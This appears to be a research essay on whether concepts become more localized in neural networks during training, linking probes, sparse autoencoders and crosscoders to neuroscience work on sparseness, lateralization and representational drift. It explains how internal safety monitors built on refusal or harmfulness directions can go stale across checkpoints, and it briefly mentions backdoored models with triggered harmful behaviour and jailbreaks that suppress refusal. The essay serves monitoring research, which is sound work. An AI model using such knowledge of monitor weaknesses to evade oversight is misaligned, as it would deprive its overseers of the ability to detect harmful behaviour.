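# Does the localization of concepts in neural networks change over training, and what does that mean for monitoring?

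## What a localized concept is and how localization is measured

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, and training adjusts these weights in many small steps to make the network good at its task. During training, the network comes to represent concepts, which are properties of its inputs. An image classifier may come to represent curves and dogs, and a language model may come to represent the tense of a verb or the fact that a page is in French. Localization describes how small a part of the network represents a concept, which could be one neuron or a weak pattern across ten thousand of them. Because training changes the weights, it can also change where a concept is represented and how concentrated it is.

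Developers want to watch for trouble inside a language model as well as in the text it produces. A monitor that does this looks for a particular pattern in the model's internal numbers. But developers keep training a model long after the first usable version exists, periodically saving copies of its weights, called checkpoints. A monitor built on one checkpoint may look in the wrong place on the next. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for reading network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that such tools degrade when researchers apply them to a different checkpoint.

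### Activations, features and directions

One example of a concept in a chat model is "this request is harmful". The model breaks a request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. The list at a given layer, for a given input, is called the activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and d is in the thousands in large models. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, so what an early layer writes can remain available to later ones.

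A direction is a vector in this space. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes one by running chat models on 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts and recording the activation at the last token. It averages the activations in each group and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction r. For a new activation h, the dot product r · h measures how far the new request lies towards the harmful side.

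A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually identify it with a direction like r. The linear representation hypothesis holds that this works in general. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and harmfulness shows some of its limits. The researchers who computed r call it the refusal direction, because earlier work had found that adding such a vector makes a model refuse benign requests and removing it suppresses refusal of harmful ones. Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in their content and in the refusal they tend to produce, and a difference of averages can mix the two. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues separated them in 2025, with a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at a token after it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*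 (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals for lack of ability.

A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to represent far more features than that. Superposition means storing the extra features along directions that overlap. It relies on few features being active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-off features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first is on, and −1 that only the second is. When both are on they cancel to 0, the same value as when both are off. If each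 is on independently with probability p, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half, however small p gets. A linear decoder's failure to read a concept well is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### Few neurons, few directions, few layers

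Saying that a concept has become "more localized" can mean that it is represented by fewer neurons, by fewer directions, or in fewer layers. These three quantities can vary separately.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for over 100 features in seven language models of different sizes. They found one neuron that responded to French text and little else. The phrase "social security" had no such dedicated neuron. Many neurons responded to it, but they were polysemantic, meaning that each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Yet the summed activity of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. A weighted sum of neurons is a direction, so this concept was localized to a direction rather than to a single neuron.

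A feature can have its own direction without having its own neuron, because of how the directions are oriented relative to the neurons. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost, because reversing the rotation restores the original arrangement.

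Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, tracked features through an 18-layer language model. Most features were strongest at a particular layer, but their strength often declined gradually on either side, and many stayed strong in most or all layers. The features' directions also drifted from layer to layer, even where their strength held up. A concept may therefore need only one direction within any given layer but still be represented throughout the network, with the direction differing between layers.

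### Measuring sparseness

For concentration in neurons, neuroscience has a standard index, which goes back to Treves and Rolls. It compares the average response with the average squared response. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) gives it in a form that runs from 0 to 1:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n), where a = (Σ rᵢ / n)² / (Σ rᵢ² / n)

For population sparseness, rᵢ is the response of neuron i, out of n, to a single input, so the measure reflects how much of the network responds to that input. For lifetime sparseness, rᵢ is the response of a single neuron to input i, out of n inputs, so the measure reflects how selective that neuron is. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) use both in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. Some papers, including *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints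 in Neural Network Models*, report *a* itself, for which low values, rather than high ones, indicate a sparse code.

Suppose four neurons respond to a harmful request with values (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 1/4, so its square is 1/16, and the mean of the squares is 1/4. Then a is (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4, and S is (3/4)/(3/4) = 1, the sparsest possible. If the response is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the squared mean and the mean of the squares are both 1/4, so a is 1 and S is 0.

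A linear readout works equally well on both responses. For the sparse response, the readout puts a weight of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the rest, and for the dense one it puts 0.5 on each. Both readouts give the harmful request a score of 1 and a harmless request that leaves all four neurons silent a score of 0. Independent noise of equal size on every neuron adds the same amount of noise to both scores, because both weight vectors have length 1. A rotation turns one response into the other, and the same rotation turns one readout into the other. Sparseness across neurons therefore depends on the basis, meaning the axes along which one measures, and a response can be readable without being sparse.

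Whether the neuron axes are meaningful depends on the part of the network. In a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from other directions. The residual stream has no such function, and Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect features there to line up with individual coordinates. A sparseness figure for the residual stream mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. The index can also give invalid values when activations are negative, which is common in the residual stream but impossible for firing rates in a brain. For example, the activations (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) have a mean of 0 and an S of 4/3.

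The sparseness index can be misleading even on suitable data. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) constructs a case in which firing to the wrong stimuli dominates the index, while strong responses to the right ones barely affect it. Population sparseness is also measured for each input, whereas localization is a property of a concept. A network could score near 1 on every prompt and still use different neurons for a bomb recipe and a forged prescription, in which case no neuron would represent "harmful" in general.

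### Probes and alarms

The linear probe is the simplest tool for finding a concept. A researcher labels a set of requests as harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, stores the activations from one layer, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the harmful requests and near 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights stay as they are, and the test of the probe is its accuracy on requests that played no part in the fitting. The vector r from earlier can also serve as w, with no fitting beyond the two averages.

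A monitor turns a probe's score into a decision by comparing it with an alarm threshold. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), a defence against prompts that trick a model into compliance, uses projections onto the refusal direction and sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean score of benign prompts, so that about 97.5% of benign prompts pass. On a service with a million benign requests a day, the other 2.5% would cause 25,000 false alarms a day. A probe is calibrated on a checkpoint if both its weights and its threshold come from that checkpoint's activations. It is stale if the model has since changed but the probe has not, and the probe's accuracy has dropped.

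Researchers often judge probes by AUC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm goes off once, correctly. If every score rises by 0.3, the AUC is still 0.75, but a harmless request now scores 0.8 and sets off the alarm. A model update can shift a monitor's scores in a similar way, causing false alarms even though the AUC still looks fine.

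To ask about neurons in particular, Gurnee and colleagues used the k-sparse probe. It has the same formula as the linear probe plus a constraint,

‖w‖₀ ≤ k,

which says that at most k of the weights may differ from zero. The hard part is choosing the neurons, since three out of 2,048 already allow some 1.4 billion combinations. One shortcut ranks neurons by how much their average activity differs between the two classes; another fits a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and repeats. The researchers ran k from 256 down to 1. If accuracy barely suffers at k = 1, some single neuron tracks the concept well. If it collapses, the reading is less certain. The concept may lie across several polysemantic neurons, or it may be a union of narrower concepts that each have a neuron, as "athlete" might be for a network with separate neurons for footballers and hockey players.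 "Harmful" looks like a good candidate for the same ambiguity.

### Dictionaries of features

Both probes need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = ReLU(E h + b), ĥ = D z + c

The encoder E turns the activation h into a long list z, and the ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and the decoder adds up the columns, weighted by the entries of z. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) kept z sparse by penalizing the sum of its entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead kept the k largest entries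 and set the rest to zero. They trained a dictionary of 16 million directions on activations from GPT-4.

To find known concepts in such a dictionary, Gao and colleagues fitted a tiny probe to each entry of z and kept the best one, repeating this for each of 61 labelled tasks. If one entry picks out harmful requests as well as a full linear probe does, the concept is concentrated in a single dictionary direction. How far to trust that conclusion is debatable, because the number of directions depends partly on the dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary may split one feature of the network into several entries. They also cite a 2026 finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

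Separate SAEs on two checkpoints would give two unrelated dictionaries, with no guarantee that entry 4,071 means the same in both. A crosscoder gets around this by training on all the activations at once, with a single list z:

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗ hₗ + b), ĥₗ = Dₗ z + cₗ

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder with l running over layers, but l can also run over models or checkpoints. It runs over checkpoints in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which applies crosscoders to the middle layers of three families of language models with public checkpoints. Entry i of z then represents the same feature at every checkpoint, and column i of Dₗ is the feature's direction at checkpoint l. The column's length measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and the angle between the columns for two checkpoints measures how far the feature has rotated. A length near zero suggests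 that the checkpoint lacks the feature, but Barez and colleagues advise treating this as a hypothesis, because some crosscoders mark features as new when they are not, and dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a new feature from an old one that has rotated.

### Readable and used

All these tools establish that a concept can be read from a network. Whether the network uses it is another matter, since an activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer consults. To find out, one has to intervene. Amnesic probing takes the probe's direction w and removes it from the activation,

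h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

then lets the model carry on from h′. If its behaviour changes, the removed part mattered, provided the removal did not damage other concepts along the way. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed their French neurons at zero, the prediction error on French text rose by 8% in a model of 70 million parameters and by only 0.2% in one of 6.9 billion, with other text nearly unaffected. The larger model presumably had more to fall back on.

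A monitor can work by reading a concept from a model's representations, even if the model doesn't use the concept. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. A simple linear detector, fitted on examples containing neither the trigger nor the behaviour, recognized the triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. This didn't require showing that the model relied on the direction the detector used. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal and may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal, so a probe for harm could detect requests that the model fails to refuse. Whether the model uses a representation may matter more over time, because further training should tend to preserve what the model needs for its task, and there is no obvious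 reason it would preserve unused representations. This is a conjecture, though, and unused representations might simply remain unchanged.

Running these measurements on a series of checkpoints can help answer three questions. The first is whether a concept's localization changes during training, and whether the concept tends to concentrate late. The second is whether a tool fitted on one checkpoint works on another checkpoint, or on a successor (a model made by further training, such as a chat version), without first fitting a map from the new activations back to the old, which is called realignment. The third is whether late concentration of a safety-relevant concept helps with monitoring. An answer to one question doesn't settle the others. For example, a concept could concentrate into a single direction that then rotates away from the probe, while another could remain spread across every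 neuron but be easy to monitor because its representation stays fixed for the rest of training.

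## Sparseness and localization in developing and learning brains

Neuroscientists were asking whether representations become more concentrated with age and practice long before researchers compared checkpoints of language models. Some track how sparseness changes as an animal grows up or learns. Others study whether a function such as language settles into a particular part of the brain, and how large that part is. Brains are much harder to measure than artificial networks, because experimenters can record only a small sample of neurons and the young and old brains they compare usually belong to different animals.

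### Visual cortex after the eyes open

Much of the work on sparseness concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. According to the sparse coding hypothesis, V1 represents each image in a way that balances accuracy against low neural activity. Models built on this principle learn units that respond to edges at particular places and angles, much as many V1 neurons do. The hypothesis seems to imply that responses should grow sparser as an animal gains visual experience.

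Berkes, White and Fiser tested this prediction on ferrets in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009). They first trained a sparse coding model on patches of natural images and confirmed that its activity became steadily sparser. Then they recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, ranging from 29 or 30 days old, when the eyes open, to 151 days old, when the animals are adult. Each ferret had 16 electrodes in its cortex and watched 25 minutes of scenes from a movie. The researchers computed lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and a simpler measure called activity sparseness, which is the share of recording sites whose activity is below a threshold at a given moment. All three fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness.

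A rise in background firing could lower the standard index even if the neurons' responses to the images, measured above background, stayed the same. Take four neurons with responses (1, 0, 0, 0), for which S is 1. Adding 0.5 to each lowers S to 1/3, although the first neuron still exceeds the others by the same amount. Activity sparseness doesn't have this problem, because its threshold moves with the firing rates in the recording, so adding a constant to every rate doesn't change it. It fell as well, so background firing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Each electrode also picked up the summed activity of several neurons, which makes a code look less sparse than it is. Berkes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between ages, which is true as long as an electrode picks up about as many neurons in an adult ferret as in a young one.

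They also tested the hypothesis without relying on age. A sparse code needs competition between neurons. Suppose two neurons represent an image whenever their activities, x₁ and x₂, satisfy x₁ + 1.3x₂ = 2. The first neuron could represent it alone with x₁ = 2, the second could do so alone with x₂ = 1.54, or both could be active in any of infinitely many combinations. To settle on one of the single-neuron answers, the neurons have to influence each other through connections within the cortex. When the researchers weakened these connections in their model, its sparseness dropped. The anaesthetic isoflurane disrupts such connections while leaving the input from the eyes mostly intact, so it should also make V1 less sparse. In three rats, recorded awake and at four depths of anaesthesia, sparseness increased instead. Most earlier reports of very sparse activity in V1 came from anaesthetized animals,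 so the waking cortex may be less sparse than those reports suggested.

Mice seem to show the opposite trend. Zylberberg and DeWeese compare the ferret data with a 2009 experiment by Rochefort and colleagues on anaesthetized mice. The experiment used two-photon calcium imaging, in which neurons glow when they are active, so that a microscope can record many of them at once. The mice were not shown anything, and the activity came in spontaneous waves that first appeared when they were eight days old. Before the eyes opened, more than 75% of the neurons took part in each wave. That share fell to 36% one day after eye opening and was 12% in adults.

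Those figures describe the share of neurons that join each wave. The waves also became more frequent, going from about one every 100 seconds at first to one every two seconds in adults. Multiplying the share by the frequency shows that a young neuron joined a wave roughly once every 130 seconds and an adult neuron roughly once every 17. Each neuron was therefore active more often, even though each wave involved fewer neurons. Mice reared in the dark went through the same change three to four days late, so vision sped up the change but wasn't necessary for it. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* (2021), which deals with a similar thinning of spontaneous events before eye opening, warns that relating this to efficient coding of images is not straightforward.

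How dense the waves appear may also depend on the recording method. Calcium signals are slow, so neurons that fire a fraction of a second apart can look as if they fired together. *Uncorrelated Neural Firing in Mouse Visual Cortex during Spontaneous Retinal Waves* (Colonnese, Shen and Murata, 2017) used electrodes to record single neurons in newborn mice without anaesthesia. Its title suggests that neurons need not fire together even when a wave spreads across most of the cortex.

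A later ferret experiment shows that the ferrets and mice didn't differ only because one group was watching a movie and the other was not. *The development of cortical circuits for motion discrimination* (Smith, Sederberg and colleagues, 2015) imaged single neurons in ferret visual cortex while the animals saw moving stimuli. In the first days after eye opening, 70% of the imaged neurons responded on a given trial. At 48 to 50 days of age, 44% did. Neurons still responded as strongly to their preferred stimulus, so the drop wasn't a general weakening of activity.

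| Study | Animals | Activity | What the researchers measured | Change with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkes and colleagues | Ferrets, 29 to 151 days | Responses to a movie, from electrodes | Three sparseness measures | Less sparse |
| Rochefort and colleagues | Mice, 8 days to adult | Spontaneous waves, from imaging | Neurons active in each wave | Sparser, from over 75% to 12% |
| Smith and colleagues | Ferrets, 29 to 50 days | Responses to moving stimuli, from imaging | Neurons responding on each trial | Sparser, from 70% to 44% |

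The two ferret studies may both be right, because responses could become sparser in the first three weeks of sight and denser in the months after. The imaging stopped at 50 days. In the electrode study, the youngest ferrets were distinguishable in pairwise comparisons only from those aged 83 days or more, and for population sparseness only from those aged 129 days or more. The stimuli also differed, and a movie contains much more for a neuron to respond to than a single moving pattern. Nobody seems to have checked by using both methods on the same ferrets.

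Even within one animal, how sparse a neural code appears can depend on the circumstances and the measure. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, recorded 217 neurons in the V1 of two macaque monkeys, first when an image appeared on the screen and then as the monkeys looked around it. When the image appeared, 116 neurons responded, compared with 187 during free viewing, which could suggest a less sparse code during free viewing. But in the upper layers of the cortex, lifetime sparseness was higher during free viewing, meaning that each neuron responded to fewer of the places the monkey looked at.

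### Neurons that change what they respond to

A monitor that reads particular neurons relies on them continuing to carry the same information. Smith and colleagues followed individual neurons in four ferrets over several days after eye opening. Most neurons with a clear preference for one direction of motion kept it and became more selective. In one analysis of these neurons, 115 kept their preferred direction and 24 reversed it by about 180 degrees, coming to respond more to their formerly weaker direction and less to the one they had preferred. A decoder fitted on the first day would read those 24 neurons backwards, even though their later responses were just as informative.

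Meanwhile, the population became much easier to read. A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and in young ferrets neurons tended to vary together. The average correlation of this noise fell from 0.125 in the youngest group to 0.010 in the oldest. To find out which change mattered most, the researchers made hybrid data sets that combined the selectivity of one age with the variability of another. In the first days after eye opening, the drop in variability did more than the rise in selectivity to help tell directions apart. A concept can therefore become easier to read because the noise falls, even if the number of neurons representing it changes little.

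A newer ferret study concerns directions in activity space instead of single neurons. The Frankfurt research institute FIAS (2025) announced the work, which is by Trägenap, Whitney and two of the researchers behind the 2015 experiment. At eye opening, visual stimuli already evoke strong patterns of activity, but the patterns vary so much between trials that it is hard to tell which stimulus caused them. With visual experience, they become reliable and low-dimensional, varying along only a few directions. They also line up with the patterns that the cortex produces spontaneously. This is the clearest case in the visual cortex of a representation concentrating into a few directions, which is the kind of concentration that matters for a linear probe. It could occur whether the number of active neurons rises or falls.

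### Learning a sparse code while becoming less sparse

Sparseness fell in the ferrets' V1, and Berkes and colleagues took this as evidence that V1 does not optimize for sparseness. They assumed that a system learning a sparse code must become sparser as it learns. Zylberberg and DeWeese showed in 2013 that this is false.

Their main model, SAILnet, has 250 simulated neurons that receive patches of natural images and inhibit one another. Each neuron has a firing threshold, which the model adjusts until the neuron fires at a set average rate. In one simulation, the neurons started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so they hardly fired at all. As the thresholds came down, all three measures from the ferret study fell. A second simulation started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition but was otherwise identical, and in it all three measures rose. Both simulations ended at very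 similar levels of sparseness. Both also learned edge detectors that resembled, equally well, the receptive fields (the patterns of light a neuron responds to) of 250 real neurons from macaque V1.

The same thing happens in SparseNet, the classic sparse coding model by Olshausen and Field. Each unit stands for a small image pattern, and the model rebuilds a picture by adding up the patterns, each multiplied by its unit's activity. The model sets the activities to minimize the sum of the error in the rebuilt picture and a penalty that grows with activity. To reproduce a feature of strength 1, a unit needs an activity of 10 if its pattern has magnitude 0.1, but only 1 if its pattern has magnitude 1. Weak patterns therefore incur a larger penalty for the same contribution, so units that would improve the picture only slightly stay nearly silent. When patterns are stronger, the penalty is smaller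 and activity spreads over more units. Training brings the average magnitude to about 0.5, whether it starts higher or lower, so a model that starts with weak patterns becomes less sparse as they grow, and one that starts with strong patterns becomes sparser.

The penalty and the target firing rate determine the final sparseness, and the starting state determines whether sparseness rises or falls to reach it. We can't tell from the ferret data whether V1 learns a sparse code unless we also know how sparse V1 was at the start compared with the level it was heading toward. In artificial networks, the designer chooses the starting weights, so neuron sparseness could rise during training simply because the network started dense.

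Independent evidence suggests that sparse coding correctly predicts the end state of development. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, applied three sparse coding models to cats reared with six kinds of abnormal vision, such as seeing stripes of only one orientation or having one eye covered. All three models reproduced the kinds of receptive fields that the cats developed. The researchers note that their claim about the outcome of development doesn't necessarily extend to its time course. Berkes and colleagues found that the activity of different recording sites became more interdependent as ferrets aged, which doesn't fit sparse coding models well because they usually aim to remove such redundancy.

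### Mice that learn sounds

Development mixes learning with growth, and training an adult animal on a task separates the two better. In *Neural Correlates of Learning Pure Tones or Natural Sounds*, Maor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2020) built a small automated chamber that mice could enter from their home cage to get water. Inside, a mouse heard either a target sound or another sound. Licking the spout after the target sound brought a drop of water, while licking after the other brought a puff of air and a nine-second wait. Once a mouse could tell the two sounds apart, the researchers made the second more like the first, until the mouse reached the smallest difference it could distinguish.

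For one group of mice, the target was a recording of the calls that mouse pups make, and the other sounds were distorted versions of it. After the training, the researchers anaesthetized the mice and recorded single neurons in the auditory cortex, the part of the cortex that processes sound. They compared 37 neurons from six trained mice with 41 from eight untrained ones. Average lifetime sparseness, computed over the syllables of the call, was 64% in the trained mice and 45% in the untrained ones. Population sparseness, the share of neurons that did not respond to a given syllable, was 70% in the trained mice and 55% in the untrained ones. Just as many neurons responded to the call as a whole in trained mice as in untrained ones, but they responded to fewer of its syllables.

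The trained mice's sparser responses to the original call and to its distorted versions were also less alike, and a linear classifier could use them to tell the sounds apart more accurately. This is the best example in this literature of learning that makes neurons both more selective and more informative about what the animal has learned. The experiment compared different animals, though, so it can't show that any particular neuron became more selective. The trained mice had also heard the calls hundreds of times, so it can't show whether practice at telling the sounds apart did more than simply hearing them.

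Another group of mice learned to tell pure tones apart, and lifetime sparseness was 88% with or without training. This may be partly because it had little room to rise. A pure tone contains a single frequency, and most neurons in the auditory cortex already respond to a narrow range of frequencies. If so, the effect of training depends on how sparse the responses are at the start, much as it does in SAILnet.

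### The map that grows and shrinks back

Training with tones did change the auditory cortex in another way. Neurons there form a rough map of sound frequencies, and each responds most strongly to one frequency, called its best frequency. After animals learn to recognize a tone, more neurons usually have best frequencies near it, which neuroscientists call map expansion. Maor and colleagues trained the mice with tones between 7.1 and 10 kHz, and afterwards more neurons had their best frequency in that range.

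It would be natural to assume that this extra representation is what improved the mice's hearing. The researchers tested this with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a neuron's response pins down a stimulus. For a neuron that fires at rate r(f) in response to frequency f, with the random variation typical of spike counts, it is

I(f) = r′(f)² / r(f),

where r′(f) is the slope of the neuron's response curve. At a neuron's best frequency the curve is at its peak and the slope is zero, so I is zero too. The neuron fires a lot there, but a small change in frequency barely changes its firing. Halfway down the side of the curve, where it might fire 5 spikes with a slope of 20 spikes per octave, I is 400/5 = 80. Moving the peaks of many neurons into the trained range can therefore put the most informative parts of their curves outside it. That is what the data suggested. Among the main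 group of neurons, which are mostly excitatory, the trained mice had more information than the untrained ones just above and below the trained range and no more within it. A class of inhibitory neurons did become more informative within the range. Their peaks had moved to its edges, which left the steep parts of their curves inside.

A larger map may help an animal learn but not be needed afterwards. In 2011, Reed and colleagues enlarged part of the map in rats without training them, by playing a tone while stimulating a deep brain region that releases the chemical acetylcholine into the cortex. Rats with the enlarged map learned to discriminate tones more quickly. Over the following weeks the map went back towards its usual layout, but the rats still discriminated tones as well as before. Maor and colleagues cite such findings as showing that map plasticity isn't necessary for better discrimination.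 They add that some groups have failed to reproduce map expansion.

The tone's representation spreads over more of the cortex while the animal learns, becoming less localized in terms of area, and then contracts again. Someone who scanned the brain only during learning would conclude that practice enlarges a sound's representation, and someone who scanned it only before training and months later might conclude that practice doesn't change its size. Individual neurons can also keep changing their responses after a skill has stabilized, so a map that has returned to its old size may not consist of the same neurons in the same roles.

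### Language and the two hemispheres

In most adults, language depends mainly on areas at the front and side of the left hemisphere. Researchers have long disputed whether it starts out there, because two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Brain scans of infants show stronger responses to language on the left, but the effects of brain injuries suggest that either side can support language. Olulade, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, in *The neural basis of language development* (2020), recount figures that Lenneberg summarized from a series of 102 people with early injuries to one hemisphere. Among children injured before they began to speak, language was late or absent in 47% of those with left-sided damage and 51% of those with right-sided damage. When surgeons removed a hemisphere before age 13, only a few patients permanently lost language, whichever side was removed. Among adults, all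 the patients who lost the left hemisphere permanently lost language, and none of those who lost the right did.

Olulade and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to scan 39 healthy children aged 4 to 13 and 14 adults. Participants heard sentences such as "a big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. As a control, they heard the recordings backwards. Average activity was mainly on the left in every age group, but a group average can hide activity that occurs in different places in different people. In individual scans, about 90% of the children aged 4 to 6 had significant activity in the mirror-image areas on the right, while more than 60% of the adults had none there. Activity on the right declined with age (correlation −0.40), while activity on the left hardly changed. These results suggest that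 language becomes more localized during childhood because the right hemisphere becomes less involved.

Many researchers have accepted some version of this account. *The use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy in tracking neurodevelopmental trajectories*, a 2023 review of studies that measure brain activity with light, also reports that left lateralization increases during childhood. *Developmental Changes in Neural Lateralization for Visual‐Spatial Function* (2025) starts from the shift from both hemispheres to the left and looks for a similar change in how children process space.

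In May 2026, a much larger study contradicted it. Ozernov-Palchik, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, scanned 273 children aged 4 to 16 and 107 adults. They located each person's language areas individually, by comparing activity while the person listened to stories with activity during similar sounds that made no sense. They then computed the balance between left and right in three ways. A typical measure of this balance is

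LI = (L − R) / (L + R),

where L and R are the amounts of activity in the two hemispheres. LI is 0 when they are equal and 1 when all of it is on the left. None of the three measures increased from childhood to adulthood. The only significant difference went the other way. They got the same answer from a third set of scans, which had come from one of the earlier studies reporting a more even balance in young children.

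The researchers suggest that tasks that require a judgment, such as whether a sentence is true, also engage a network for general mental effort that spans both hemispheres. If young children find the task harder, their brains will look less lateralized for reasons largely unrelated to language. Olulade and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving younger children easier words, and the decline in the right frontal area remained after they allowed for accuracy and reaction time. But these are imperfect measures of effort, and their youngest group had only ten children, against 47 in the newer study. The case for a shift after the age of four now looks weak. What happens before four is still open, since neither team scanned children that young.

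The language areas were in their adult locations by age four, but they continued to develop. Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues found that, in the larger of their two main groups, the left hemisphere's extra response to language was about 1.05% of the scanner signal in middle childhood and 1.54% in adults doing the same task. Activity in the different language areas also became more strongly correlated.

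Children can recover language after losing the left hemisphere because the young right hemisphere seems to be able to take it on, even if it does comparatively little language processing in a healthy brain. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists* (2022) proposes that people begin life with a bias towards the left that an early injury can overcome, and cites many cases in which language developed successfully on the right after a left-hemisphere stroke around birth. Newport and colleagues found in 2022 that in young people who had had such strokes, language occupied the areas on the right that mirror the usual ones on the left. The range of places where a brain could handle a function narrows with age, even if the place where it does handle it stays the same.

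### Face areas in infants and children

The brain's face areas show a similar separation between location and size. In adults, the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds much more to faces than to other things. It is smaller in children and continues to grow for years, so it was long plausible that face areas emerge slowly through experience. But in 2022, Kosakowski and colleagues scanned infants between two and nine months old with equipment designed for their heads, and found responses selective for faces, scenes and bodies at the locations of the corresponding adult areas.

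A face-selective region can be in place within months of birth and still take more than a decade to reach its full size. Face recognition therefore localizes early if localization is judged by place, but it becomes less confined with age if judged by area, because it spreads over more cortex.

### Is there a general trend?

These cases make it plausible that a function's rough location can be settled long before its responses are strong, reliable and selective. Language, faces and the ferrets' sense of motion direction all fit this pattern to some extent. The cases don't support a broader rule that brains concentrate their representations late. Even the narrower claim is tentative, because the imaging of infants and children averages over many thousands of neurons at each point, so a stable region could contain neurons that constantly change their roles.

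In almost every comparison above, something besides experience also differs. An older ferret has a more mature cortex as well as more visual experience, and mice that grew up in the dark still developed sparser spontaneous activity. An artificial network usually has all its neurons and connections from the start, so training alone accounts for what changes. Researchers can also show the same inputs to every checkpoint and record every neuron. This removes several of the reasons why the ferret studies are hard to reconcile, but not the two raised by Zylberberg and DeWeese and by Ito and colleagues. A trend in a network can still depend on how the network started and on which kind of sparseness researchers measure.

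## Brain decoders that stop working as neural activity drifts

A decoder, like a probe, is fit to recorded activity, in this case to predict something an animal perceives or does. In several brain areas, a decoder fit on one day's recordings gets worse over the following weeks even though the animal behaves as before, because the neurons that carry the information change. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. It happens in adult animals, so it differs from developmental changes.

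### A month in the same maze

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. To get a reward, a mouse had to turn left or right at the end depending on whether the walls at the start were white or black. Once the mice rarely made mistakes, the researchers imaged the same neurons almost every day for about a month. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into what it does. Mice need this area for the task, since silencing it in another group reduced accuracy from about 85% to just above chance.

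On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about the type of trial (white and left, or black and right). Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. As some neurons lost their preference for one type of trial, others gained one, so a decoder refitted each day always worked about equally well.

A decoder fitted on one day and tested on a later day did worse as the gap grew, but it stayed above chance. To see why, suppose a decoder averages ten neurons that each fire one more spike on white trials than on black ones, so the average differs by 1 between the two types of trial. If six of the neurons lose their preference, the difference shrinks to 0.4 but keeps the right sign. If those six reverse their preference instead, the difference becomes −0.2, and the decoder is wrong more often than right. In the mice, fewer than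 5% of neurons reversed.

When the mice learned a third and a fourth wall pattern, their representation of the old task kept drifting from day to day at about the same rate as before, even though the neurons that responded to the new patterns tended to be those that had recently responded to the old patterns.

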